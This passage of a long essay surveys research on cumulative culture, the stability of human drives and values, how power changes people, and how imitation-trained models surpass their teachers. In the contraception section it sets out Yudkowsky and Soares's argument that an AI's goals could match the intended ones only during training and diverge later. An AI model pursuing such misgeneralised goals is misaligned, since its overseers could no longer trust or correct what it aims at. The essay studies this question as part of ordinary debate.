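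The other result, that seeing more planes made things worse, may not contradict Henrich, because learners in his model copy only the best person, while Fay and colleagues made theirs look at every plane, good and bad. The students still tended to copy the better planes, but they copied less accurately when they had more to look at. Fay and colleagues suspect that this overloaded their memory.

In experiments where people could look directly at the best example, larger groups mostly did better. *Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes an experiment in which Derex, Beugin and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game for 15 rounds. The players drew arrowheads and fishing nets, and each could view one design by another member, chosen by its score. The larger groups developed more effective designs.

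Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues gave people harder tasks, such as tying complicated knots. In some chains each person could learn from one member of the previous generation, and in others from five. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the chains with five did much better. Fay and colleagues note that most participants who had a choice watched only one person, usually a high scorer. So having five people to learn from helped mainly because participants could pick a better one.

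The larger groups' advantage in the computer game is disputed. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex and colleagues replied that some questions require analysis at one level and others at more than one. The level matters because the best of 16 people will usually beat the best of 2 even if nobody has learned anything. A society can rely on its best boatbuilder, so the best result often matters most, but it isn't evidence that the average member has become more skilled.

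Together, the experiments support the claim that larger groups make more progress when their members can tell who is doing well and have enough time to learn from them, but not the broader claim that more people always means more progress.

### Having more to learn

Henrich's model has one skill that can improve forever, but in real life an improvement often depends on earlier ones, which a newcomer has to learn first. For example, nobody can learn calculus without arithmetic. Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) modeled the effect of this extra learning and found that culture reaches a limit, because learners eventually have no time left to add anything. The limit was higher when learners copied each trait from whoever was best at it than when they copied everything from the most successful person.

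Specialisation is one way around the problem. No one person needs to know how to make every part of a ship, as long as people can put the parts together. This makes recombination very important. Mesoudi and Thornton cite a study of American patents which found that the share of inventions combining two or more earlier ones had increased since 1870. In some models of culture, recombination makes the number of traits grow exponentially.

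Constant contact isn't always best, because if everyone copies the same leading design, nobody explores the alternatives. The review of experiments mentioned earlier reports that cumulative culture is more likely in larger groups and in partially connected ones, where people can develop different solutions before they compare them. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which separate populations build up their own knowledge and occasional migrants then bring it together, producing combinations that neither population had. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that diversity gives a society more ideas to combine but can also hinder innovation, because people who do things very differently may find it hard to learn from one another.

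### What other animals do

Homing pigeons meet the four core criteria for cumulative culture. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, one pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this for five generations. By the end, the pairs flew shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that had flown just as often.

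Wild animals provide suggestive evidence too. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) discusses bighorn sheep that people had moved to unfamiliar country. At first the sheep rarely migrated and were poor at finding fresh grass. Sheep and moose populations that had lived in a place longer followed the spring growth better, which suggests that they had built up knowledge of the land over many decades. But the researchers compared different herds, so they did not see any one herd learn.

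Our closer relatives have done less well in some experiments. Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. The children generally reached the top rewards, especially those who imitated and taught one another. The chimpanzees and capuchins very rarely got that far. In another study, five chimpanzees learned to get food by dipping a stick into a box. When a person then showed them how to open the box and get all the food, only one switched to the new method.

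Caldwell and colleagues think these failures prove less than they seem to. An animal may fail because the task doesn't suit it. Even animals that stick to their old methods could have cumulative culture if newcomers copied the more successful animals. Henrich's model works this way, since nobody in it has to abandon an old method.

So what do people have that pigeons don't? Mesoudi and Thornton suggest five further features, which they found in human culture but in no other species as of 2018:

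- **Dependence.** Later steps need earlier ones, as when mathematicians built a proof of the four colour theorem on a series of partial solutions.
- **Branching.** One line of tools splits into several, such as the bow and the spear-thrower.
- **Recombination.** People join ideas from different lines.
- **New uses.** Builders used the iron hinges of cathedral and castle doors to hang ships' rudders, and Viagra began as a treatment for angina.
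- **New goals.** Cars created a demand for better rubber tyres, which nobody had needed before.

A pigeon's route can improve only until it is straight, but human technology has no obvious limit, because each of these features gives people more things to try. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that these features, rather than the four core criteria, account for humanity's success.

Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Tomasello had earlier argued that animals have only the kind of culture that an individual could easily have invented alone. That view became harder to maintain in 2024, when researchers reported in separate studies that bumblebees and chimpanzees could learn from trained companions to solve puzzles that none of them had solved alone. But people had trained the first solvers, so neither species had built up the solution for itself. In the same year, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed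 a view close to Mesoudi and Thornton's, that human culture is unique because it is open-ended, not because it is cumulative.

Nobody has found a single mental ability that explains the difference. Candidates include imitation, teaching and an explicit awareness of what one knows and whom one should copy. Dunstone, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) tested the last of these in *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*. Adults searched a grid for hidden rewards after seeing someone else's choices, sometimes while holding numbers in memory, which should interfere with deliberate thought. They made more errors when they had to remember numbers, but when Dunstone and colleagues simulated many generations of such players, scores still improved almost as much. This is some evidence against the explicit-awareness theory, though participants could see exactly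 which earlier choices had been right, and working that out is often the main difficulty in real life.

Mesoudi and Thornton doubt that there is a single such ability. They also point out that culture can improve the minds that produce it. Reading and writing, for example, are inventions that seem to make people more intelligent.

### What counts as an improvement

A shorter route saves a pigeon energy, just as it did for its ancestors. People's standards are less fixed. Smartphones and quantum physics don't obviously help anyone have more surviving children, which is what natural selection favors. Mesoudi and Thornton suggest that in modern societies we should often measure success by wealth or status instead.

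Henrich's equation doesn't include what a skill is for. It would apply equally to making poisons and making medicines, so it can explain how ability accumulates but not why people use it as they do. That depends on what they want, and accumulated culture can change how they pursue it. For example, people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could afford to feed. Mesoudi and Thornton cite one possible explanation, that children now have so much accumulated knowledge to learn that each costs much more to raise.

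## Do human motives stay the same while human ability grows?

The argument from human learners assumes that people keep recognisably human motives as they become more capable. This is true in the sense that everyone we know of, from !Kung foragers to Nobel laureates, gets hungry, wants company and minds what other people think. But people have also wanted very different things, some of them appalling. Aristotle, who knew more than almost anyone of his time, thought some people were slaves by nature.

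Human motives include both drives and values, and drives could stay constant while values change. Drives are wants that people have without learning them, such as hunger and attachment to caregivers. Values are views about what matters, such as freedom or tradition, and they vary a lot between people and between centuries.

### Over a single life

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, and estimated how average levels change between the ages of 15 and 90. The table gives the changes in standard deviations. (One standard deviation is about the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84 percent of people.)

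| Trait | What high scorers are like | Average change from age 15 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociable, energetic | −0.78 |
| Openness | Curious, imaginative | −0.54 |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, reliable | +0.48 |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, easily upset | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | Kind, cooperative | +0.22 |

Of the personality traits, agreeableness changes least. The others change about as much as income or life satisfaction, or more. Yet Wright and colleagues found that the Americans they surveyed expected personality to change less than nearly anything else about a person. But an average can stay level while individuals change a lot in opposite directions. Traits also describe how people tend to feel and behave, which isn't quite the same as what they want.

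Surveys of values get closer to that. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and repeatedly asked them how important nine values were to them. Benevolence, or caring for the people close to you, was the most important overall. To measure stability, Leijen and colleagues ranked people by how much they cared about each value in 2008 and again in 2020. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed places and about 0 would mean that the first ranking didn't predict the second.

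The 12-year correlation is only 0.44, but much of that instability is probably noise. The correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, and people's values can hardly have changed that much in a year. If we assume they didn't change at all that year, so that the shortfall was all measurement error, the corrected 12-year correlation is 0.44 divided by 0.53, or about 0.83, which means that people's values do change, but slowly.

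The youngest adults changed most. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, likewise found that Germans' values kept developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. There is little other evidence to check this against. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, a later paper, mentions only these two projects as having followed values across all of adult life.

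### Unusual ability and expertise

Young adulthood is also when many people learn the most, so perhaps learning is what changes them. If so, the direction of the change isn't consistent. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that 244 students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years, more than three times the average change over a whole lifetime. But *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, which followed students through four years of college, found no average change in agreeableness. Part of the rise among medical students may come from learning that doctors are supposed to sound caring.

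Cleverer people don't seem to want very different things either. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones pooled a huge number of studies and found hardly any relation between mental ability and overall agreeableness. Compassion, one part of agreeableness, had a correlation of 0.26 with general mental ability, so each accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the other. Politeness, the other part, was slightly lower in abler people. A smaller study, *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found that abler people were less agreeable, with a correlation of −0.24, though its measure of agreeableness also included hostility and paranoia.

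*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed up 1,650 Americans who had scored in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning at about age 13. Some forty years later, about 4 percent had tenure at a major research university, and the group had secured 681 patents. Yet both the men and the women overwhelmingly named family as the most important part of a meaningful life, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows*. The men were also much keener than the women on working 50 hours a week. *Doing Well and Doing Good*, a study of gifted Korean teenagers, similarly reports that many of them valued relationships and civic duty as well as achievement.

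*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) summarises a series of studies in which even ethics professors behaved no better, on average, than other professors on matters such as voting, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019) found much the same among 417 professors in German-speaking countries, except that the ethicists did better on vegetarianism.

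So people can learn a great deal, even about morality, without coming to want very different things. But the range of ability here is small, since all of these people had much the same kind of brain.

### Fairness, trust and slavery

Differences between societies are larger. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing.

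No society played that way, but average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some groups in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where they relied more on cooperation outside the family.

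A generous offer in the ultimatum game may only show that the proposer fears a refusal. In the dictator game the second player cannot refuse, and people still gave money away. So people in very different places showed some concern for others, or for how they looked to others, but their ideas of a fair share varied with where they lived.

Trust also varies. People in Western countries tend to be unusually individualistic and trusting of strangers, and less loyal to their own group. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the medieval Church's bans on marriage between cousins. Schulz calls the result a "systematic dismantling of strong kin networks" in George Mason University's *New research tests correlation between Catholic Church and intensive kinship*. He says in the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church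 ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019) that European kinship was much like everyone else's before the bans.

This is a correlation across populations that differ in many other ways, and the Church did not choose at random where to impose its rules, so I would not put much weight on the particular cause.

The differences are well documented, though, and they show how much the reach of people's attachment to family can vary, even though everyone has that attachment. The Western pattern is not simply an improvement. Jonathan Beauchamp, who worked on the study, points out in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that close families provide a financial safety net.

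Slavery is probably the starkest case of changed values. For thousands of years people in many societies kept slaves, and few free people objected to slavery itself. Then opinion in Britain turned within a few decades. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Historians still argue about why. Eric Williams claimed in 1944 that slavery had become less profitable for Britain, and Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was thriving when Parliament banned it.

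Abolitionists appealed to sympathy and the wish for approval, motives people already had. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling African man with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and wearing it in bracelets and hairpins became fashionable. Enslaved people had never needed persuading that slavery should end, and those in Haiti won their freedom by revolt.

Slave traders and abolitionists both had recognisably human motives, so humanlike motives are a weak guarantee of good conduct. Someone can have ordinary sympathy and still do terrible things to people they don't feel it for.

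### When people gain power

Students who surpass their teachers seldom gain much power over them, so people who gain a lot of power may be better evidence of how a large advantage affects people. But some of the most famous experiments on power are unreliable. In Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and Zimbardo blamed the situation. Thibault Le Texier later found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards to be harsh.

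In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to write about a time they had power over someone, and then to draw the letter E on their foreheads. These people were more likely than others to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. Galinsky took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. Ten years later, a large replication project called Many Labs 3 failed to find the effect.

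Experiments in which people can take money from others seem more informative. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let some participants act as leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could pay themselves more at the expense of the group as a whole. Those with more followers and more options did so more often. People who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

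Outside the laboratory, Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared Indian politicians who won parliamentary seats with the runners-up. The winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. This also held in very close elections, where the winners were probably no greedier than the losers to begin with. Most of the difference came from politicians who became ministers.

Robin Burgess and colleagues studied road building in Kenya between 1963 and 2011. Districts that shared the president's ethnicity received about twice as much road spending as they would have otherwise, but this favouritism disappeared during periods of democracy. Jomo Kenyatta and Daniel arap Moi each governed under both democracy and autocracy. Their feelings about their own ethnic groups are unlikely to have changed whenever the constitution did, so their circumstances are the more likely explanation.

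### Restraints from outside

Until 2002, diplomats in New York could ignore parking fines, which created a natural experiment in how people behave when the law can't be enforced against them. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from Norway and Sweden left no fines unpaid, while those from Kuwait averaged nearly 250 unpaid tickets each per year. When the city began to confiscate offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent.

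Some diplomats evidently behaved well without any threat of punishment. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* reports that rates of cousin marriage in their home countries help predict which ones did, which suggests that they brought their habits with them. But violations fell far too quickly in 2002 for a change in values to be the cause. If we had seen only the years after 2002, we would have overestimated how much most diplomats cared about the rules.

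The same problem affects any argument from human decency. People depend on others who can refuse to help them, and they have reputations to lose. Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, and he eventually dies. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and their successors then reversed some of their policies.

Byrnes has wavered on how much people's decency depends on the chance of getting caught. He thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for about thirty years. People also do the right thing out of pride, even when they expect everyone to scorn them. Byrnes concludes that motives like these could survive an extreme imbalance of power, though not automatically. Human history can't settle whether they would, because nobody has ever been powerful enough to do without everyone else.

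### Inherited drives or learned values

Restraints can explain why people behave well, but not why they keep wanting food, friends and respect. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), attributes these lasting desires to innate drives, which come from genes and make some experiences rewarding and others unpleasant. People learn almost everything they know during their lives, but learning doesn't rewrite these drives. For example, knowing exactly why sugar tastes sweet doesn't make it taste any less sweet.

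He illustrates this with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designed human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted them to pass on their genes, so she gave them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tested the design in Africa, left it running and came back in 2025. The drives remained, but people were drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking Ozempic because they didn't like how hungry she had made them.

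Byrnes thinks people's drives stay the same but their wants change, because wants depend on both the drives and everything people have learned. He thinks the drives behind our most cherished values are social. The two that matter most, in his account, make us feel good when other people feel good and when other people think well of us. A child raised among Quakers and a child raised among slave traders can both have the second drive and become proud of opposite things.

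Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put more weight on learning. They argue that genes can't directly specify a value such as justice, because each brain forms its own concept of justice and the genes can't locate it. In their view, genes can specify only fairly simple rewards, and values then develop from what a person was doing and thinking about when the rewards came.

Byrnes accepts much of this. He doesn't think even the desire for status could be innate as such, because status is too abstract. The disagreement is over how much the drives determine the final result. People with much the same drives made very different offers in the ultimatum game, which suggests that learning matters too. Shared experience might also explain some of what people everywhere have in common, since every child starts out helpless and has to get along with others.

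But common experience doesn't seem to be enough. Some children show little guilt or empathy although they grow up in ordinary homes. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied this in thousands of pairs of seven-year-old twins, whose teachers rated their behaviour. Viding's team estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest, and that the home the twins shared accounted for very little. Twin studies rest on disputed assumptions, and genes may act partly by changing how others treat a child. Still, the result fits the idea that an ordinary upbringing produces ordinary concern for others only in a child with the right drives. Inherited drives seem to explain more of what stays constant in human values, although culture seems to explain much of the variation.

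### Contraception and genetic fitness

Yudkowsky and Soares see human history as a warning about motives. Natural selection favoured people according to their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they passed on, including through relatives. In a 2022 passage quoted by Byrnes, Soares wrote that people who became able to reason about fitness did not start pursuing it: "Instead, they invent condoms". Yudkowsky argues that the same could happen to an AI. Reality corrects mistaken beliefs, so ability carries over to new situations, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

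One reply, which Byrnes attributes to Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, is that evolution did fairly well, since humans have not gone extinct and most still want children. Byrnes grants both points about humans but notes that if people really cared about genetic fitness, men would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

Pope makes a more basic objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the comparison misdescribes how people come to have their values. Each modern person's brain has learned from modern surroundings since birth, rather than being trained in the Stone Age and then released into a world with condoms. In his terms, ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs", so a difference in their behavior is no evidence of how one trained system will behave when its environment changes.

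This is a good objection to the usual form of the argument, but it doesn't cover every case. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. The pill gave them a new option that suited what they already wanted.

For the same reason, contraception is a poor example of people losing a motive as they became more capable. Stone Age people did not want to maximise their genetic fitness, since they had never heard of it. They wanted sex and loved their children, and in their circumstances that was enough to produce descendants. The motives lasted and the result changed. That supports the premise that people keep their drives, but it would be little comfort to Ev, who cared about the result. (Whether a language model has any counterpart to such drives is a separate matter.)

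### What came from the teachers

Teachers and parents do pass on some motives, such as moral values. Quakers were among the first to organise against slavery, and they brought up their children to oppose it. But the values people learn from one another are the ones that differ most between societies. Babies want comfort and company before anyone has taught them anything, whatever values their parents hold.

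Faraday learned much of his chemistry from Davy, but he didn't acquire Davy's taste for rank. Davy accepted a knighthood, then a baronetcy, and became president of the Royal Society. Faraday had grown up in the Sandemanian church, a small and strict Christian sect, and when leading members of the Society offered him the presidency, he turned it down. Yet he was deeply upset when people accused him of stealing Wollaston's idea, a reaction he hadn't needed to learn from Davy.

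## How can a model that only imitates people outdo them?

Faraday could check whether he was right by watching a needle, but a language model in pretraining has no such test. It only learns to predict what people wrote, so one might expect it to become, at best, about as good as the people it copies.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term transcendence for when a model outperforms the experts it imitated. The model's average score on some set of test questions must be higher than the best expert's.

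### Voting for the best move

A model that has learned to imitate chess players gives every possible move a probability. If 40 percent of the players chose a certain move in some position, a good imitator gives that move a probability of 40 percent. The software then picks a move at random according to these probabilities.

Developers can tilt the choice with a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

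new probability of move i = p_i^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all moves j)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities of the model's moves unchanged. Below 1, popular moves become more likely and unpopular ones less likely, and close to 0 the model nearly always plays the most popular move.

Suppose that 40 percent of players find the best move and 15 percent choose each of four worse ones. A temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.0225 for each of the others. The five results add up to 0.25, so the best move's share rises to 64 percent. Suppose instead that the other 60 percent of players all choose the same worse move. The table gives the model's chance of playing the best move in each case.

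| Temperature | Mistakes spread over four moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 16% |

The players are equally good in both columns. A low temperature works like a vote, and a vote removes mistakes only when people make different ones. When most people share an error, a low temperature makes the model wrong more often than they are. The same applies to moral opinions. If most British writing on slavery in some period defended it, a model trained on that writing and run at a low temperature would defend slavery more consistently than the writers did.

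Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealised learner with unlimited data and the ability to fit any pattern. They assumed that all the experts face the same questions and contribute equally to the data. At a temperature of 1, the model's score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. The model can outscore the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, the experts' most popular answers score better on average than the best expert does.

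A single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random meets this condition. So does a group of specialists who each know one field and guess in all the others, as long as the test covers at least two of their fields. If one person in ten knows an answer and the other nine guess among 20 possibilities, the right answer wins the vote with 14.5 percent of the total, while each wrong one gets 4.5 percent.

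Simon, the deaf boy whose signing was more regular than his parents', did something similar when he turned their most common usage into a rule.

### The chess models

To test the idea on real players, Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models were small, with 50 million parameters, and were trained only on the written moves and the result of each game, without the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

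At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though one of the paper's analyses puts the first nearer 1450. The first model was therefore rated 450 to 500 points above its best teachers, and the second about 200 points above. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead is expected to score about 93 percent, counting draws as half. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

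Most of the gain came from a few positions. A weak player can play sensible moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Other weak players also blunder, but often in different positions or ways, so the blunder loses the vote. When Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the 1000-rated model's moves, they found that a low temperature increased its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 points in some. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent.

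Zhang and colleagues suggest that this stopped working at 1500 because a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1000-rated player is rather like a 1500-rated player who does. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. As they expected, the moves varied most in the group rated up to 1000 and least in the group rated up to 1500.

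This evidence comes from only three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. But the explanation also accounts for why two models with such different teachers ended up at about the same level. Voting removes the mistakes that players make differently, leaving only those that come from what none of them know.

A model like this makes humanlike moves, because at a low temperature it mostly plays what many of its teachers would have played. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are no evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not. The players presumably wanted to win, whereas training rewarded the model only for predicting their moves, so it surpassed them in ability without any obvious need for a desire to win.

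Zhang and colleagues also found that language models with up to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at low temperatures. I expect voting to be less reliable in longer writing. A chess move is only a few characters long, so choosing the most likely characters usually produces the most popular move. But the same idea can begin with many different words, so the most likely first word may not lead to the most popular idea.

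### Specialists who write about what they know

People don't all write about the same things, though. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. In **skill denoising**, the model averages out people's errors. In **skill selection**, it answers each question as people who know the subject would. In **skill generalization**, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

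Skill selection can work without lowering the temperature. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 percent in the other's, each scores 60 percent on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. But if each of them wrote 80 percent of the text about their own field, a model that copies the mixture will score 78 percent. Zhang and colleagues rule this out in their proof only by assuming that everyone contributes equally on every question.

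Abreu and colleagues tested all three with an invented world, so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand. They took the links between people, places and other things in the database Wikidata and replaced the names with fictional ones. Simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones, then wrote paragraphs of simple statements about this world. For the first two experiments, Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and had it complete statements about the world.

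In the denoising experiment, the experts made their errors independently. With 100 experts who were right about 20 percent of the facts, the model got more than 80 percent right at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

For skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of particular areas. Even when each expert knew just 1 percent of the world, the model became nearly perfect with enough experts. It did better the more closely they kept to their own areas. Even in the loosest version, though, experts were five times as likely to include a fact from an area they knew perfectly as one from an area they knew nothing about. On many real subjects, however, the most knowledgeable people don't write the most.

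People do something like skill selection when they look for a good teacher, as do the learners in Henrich's model. But those learners can see who is good. The model in this experiment couldn't, and learned whatever appeared most often, so it depended on people staying silent when they didn't know.

### Joining two people's facts

Skill generalization is harder. One expert might know whom a woman married, and another might know where that man was born, but neither can say where the woman's husband was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger, billion-parameter model on single facts from many experts. To teach it the form of the question, they added up to 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps. They then asked it two-step questions for which no expert knew both steps.

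| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts based on which names often occur together | 20% |
| Model trained on all 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Model writes down the intermediate step | Over 60% |

More two-step examples steadily improved the result, but the success was modest. The model knew nearly all the single facts, so it usually had both pieces of the answer, but it failed to combine them about two-thirds of the time. Writing down the intermediate step helped because it split a question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this reduces the problem to skill selection.

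The human counterpart is Don Swanson, who read about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome in separate sets of papers. But Swanson noticed for himself that the two were worth connecting, whereas in the experiment Abreu and colleagues chose which facts to connect and named both steps in the question.

### Predicting Brahe's journal

The Brahe thought experiment in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests how an AI could go beyond everything people know. To predict Brahe's entries for Mars well, an AI would have to work out, for example, when the planet will appear to stop and move backwards against the stars for some weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI would have every reason to develop insights Brahe never could, because people sometimes record things they can't fully predict.

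This works because the journal contains information about Mars that didn't come from Brahe's understanding. Brahe was more like an instrument than a teacher. If the task were to predict his opinions instead, a better model would reproduce his mistakes more accurately, including his belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

How much would the AI have to understand? In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had never seen. They then gave it a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using anything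 like this law to predict orbits, it should have learned the new task easily.

The network predicted forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got a different one for each group of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible. The network seems to have learned a patchwork of rules that predicted orbits well but were useless for anything else.

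They found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same next moves as the real one, so the networks had learned as much about the board as the task required.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and 10 values of the force, and asked for the other 440. The models mostly did badly. I would not make much of this, because the instructions called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force. Newton's law was surely in their training data, but the models had to work out that it was relevant.

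*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the orbit network failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it never did so well. Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the actual coordinates and added a little noise during training so it would learn to handle its own errors.

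They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how accurately they could read two kinds of information from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Shape of the planet's ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given a long record of positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, but given only two it had to work out the force, as Newton would. The ellipse gave better predictions, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Training a network to predict orbits as well as possible therefore encourages it to learn ellipses but does little to move it on to gravity. Liu and colleagues got the network to learn gravity by removing all but two positions, and they knew to leave two because they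 already knew Newton's laws.

I think this supports the Brahe argument roughly up to Kepler's discovery that orbits are ellipses, which would be enough to surpass Brahe. But training on prediction favours whatever predicts the records at hand, which may not be the deepest explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a library also describes tides, pendulums and cannonballs, and that a single law covering all of them would be more useful than a separate trick for each. That seems plausible, but the orbit experiments can't settle it because their networks were trained only on orbits.

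Language models trained only on old books come closer to a test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes several. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. When asked about light knocking electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing sentences that only sounded like physics.

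Even the successes are hard to interpret. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a page for one version of the model, its training included reinforcement learning on puzzles of just this kind, so it wasn't only imitating. The standard version had also seen some later text, according to another page, Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The failures are inconclusive too, because the base model learned from about 22 billion words and word fragments, a tiny amount by current standards. A model trained on more text might be better at physics.

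*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on text from before 1931. After seeing a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, models of this kind could sometimes write new ones that worked, given 100 attempts at each problem. This is striking because the models had never read about digital computers. But the examples came from people who knew Python, and the test counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so someone else had to check which one it was.

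### What copying leaves out

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the missing ability is a kind of reasoning. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes finding a pattern in many observations from inventing an explanation when there are few. Einstein had very little data that called for general relativity, so he can't have found it by summarising data. Zahavy argues that language models could prove what follows from Einstein's assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

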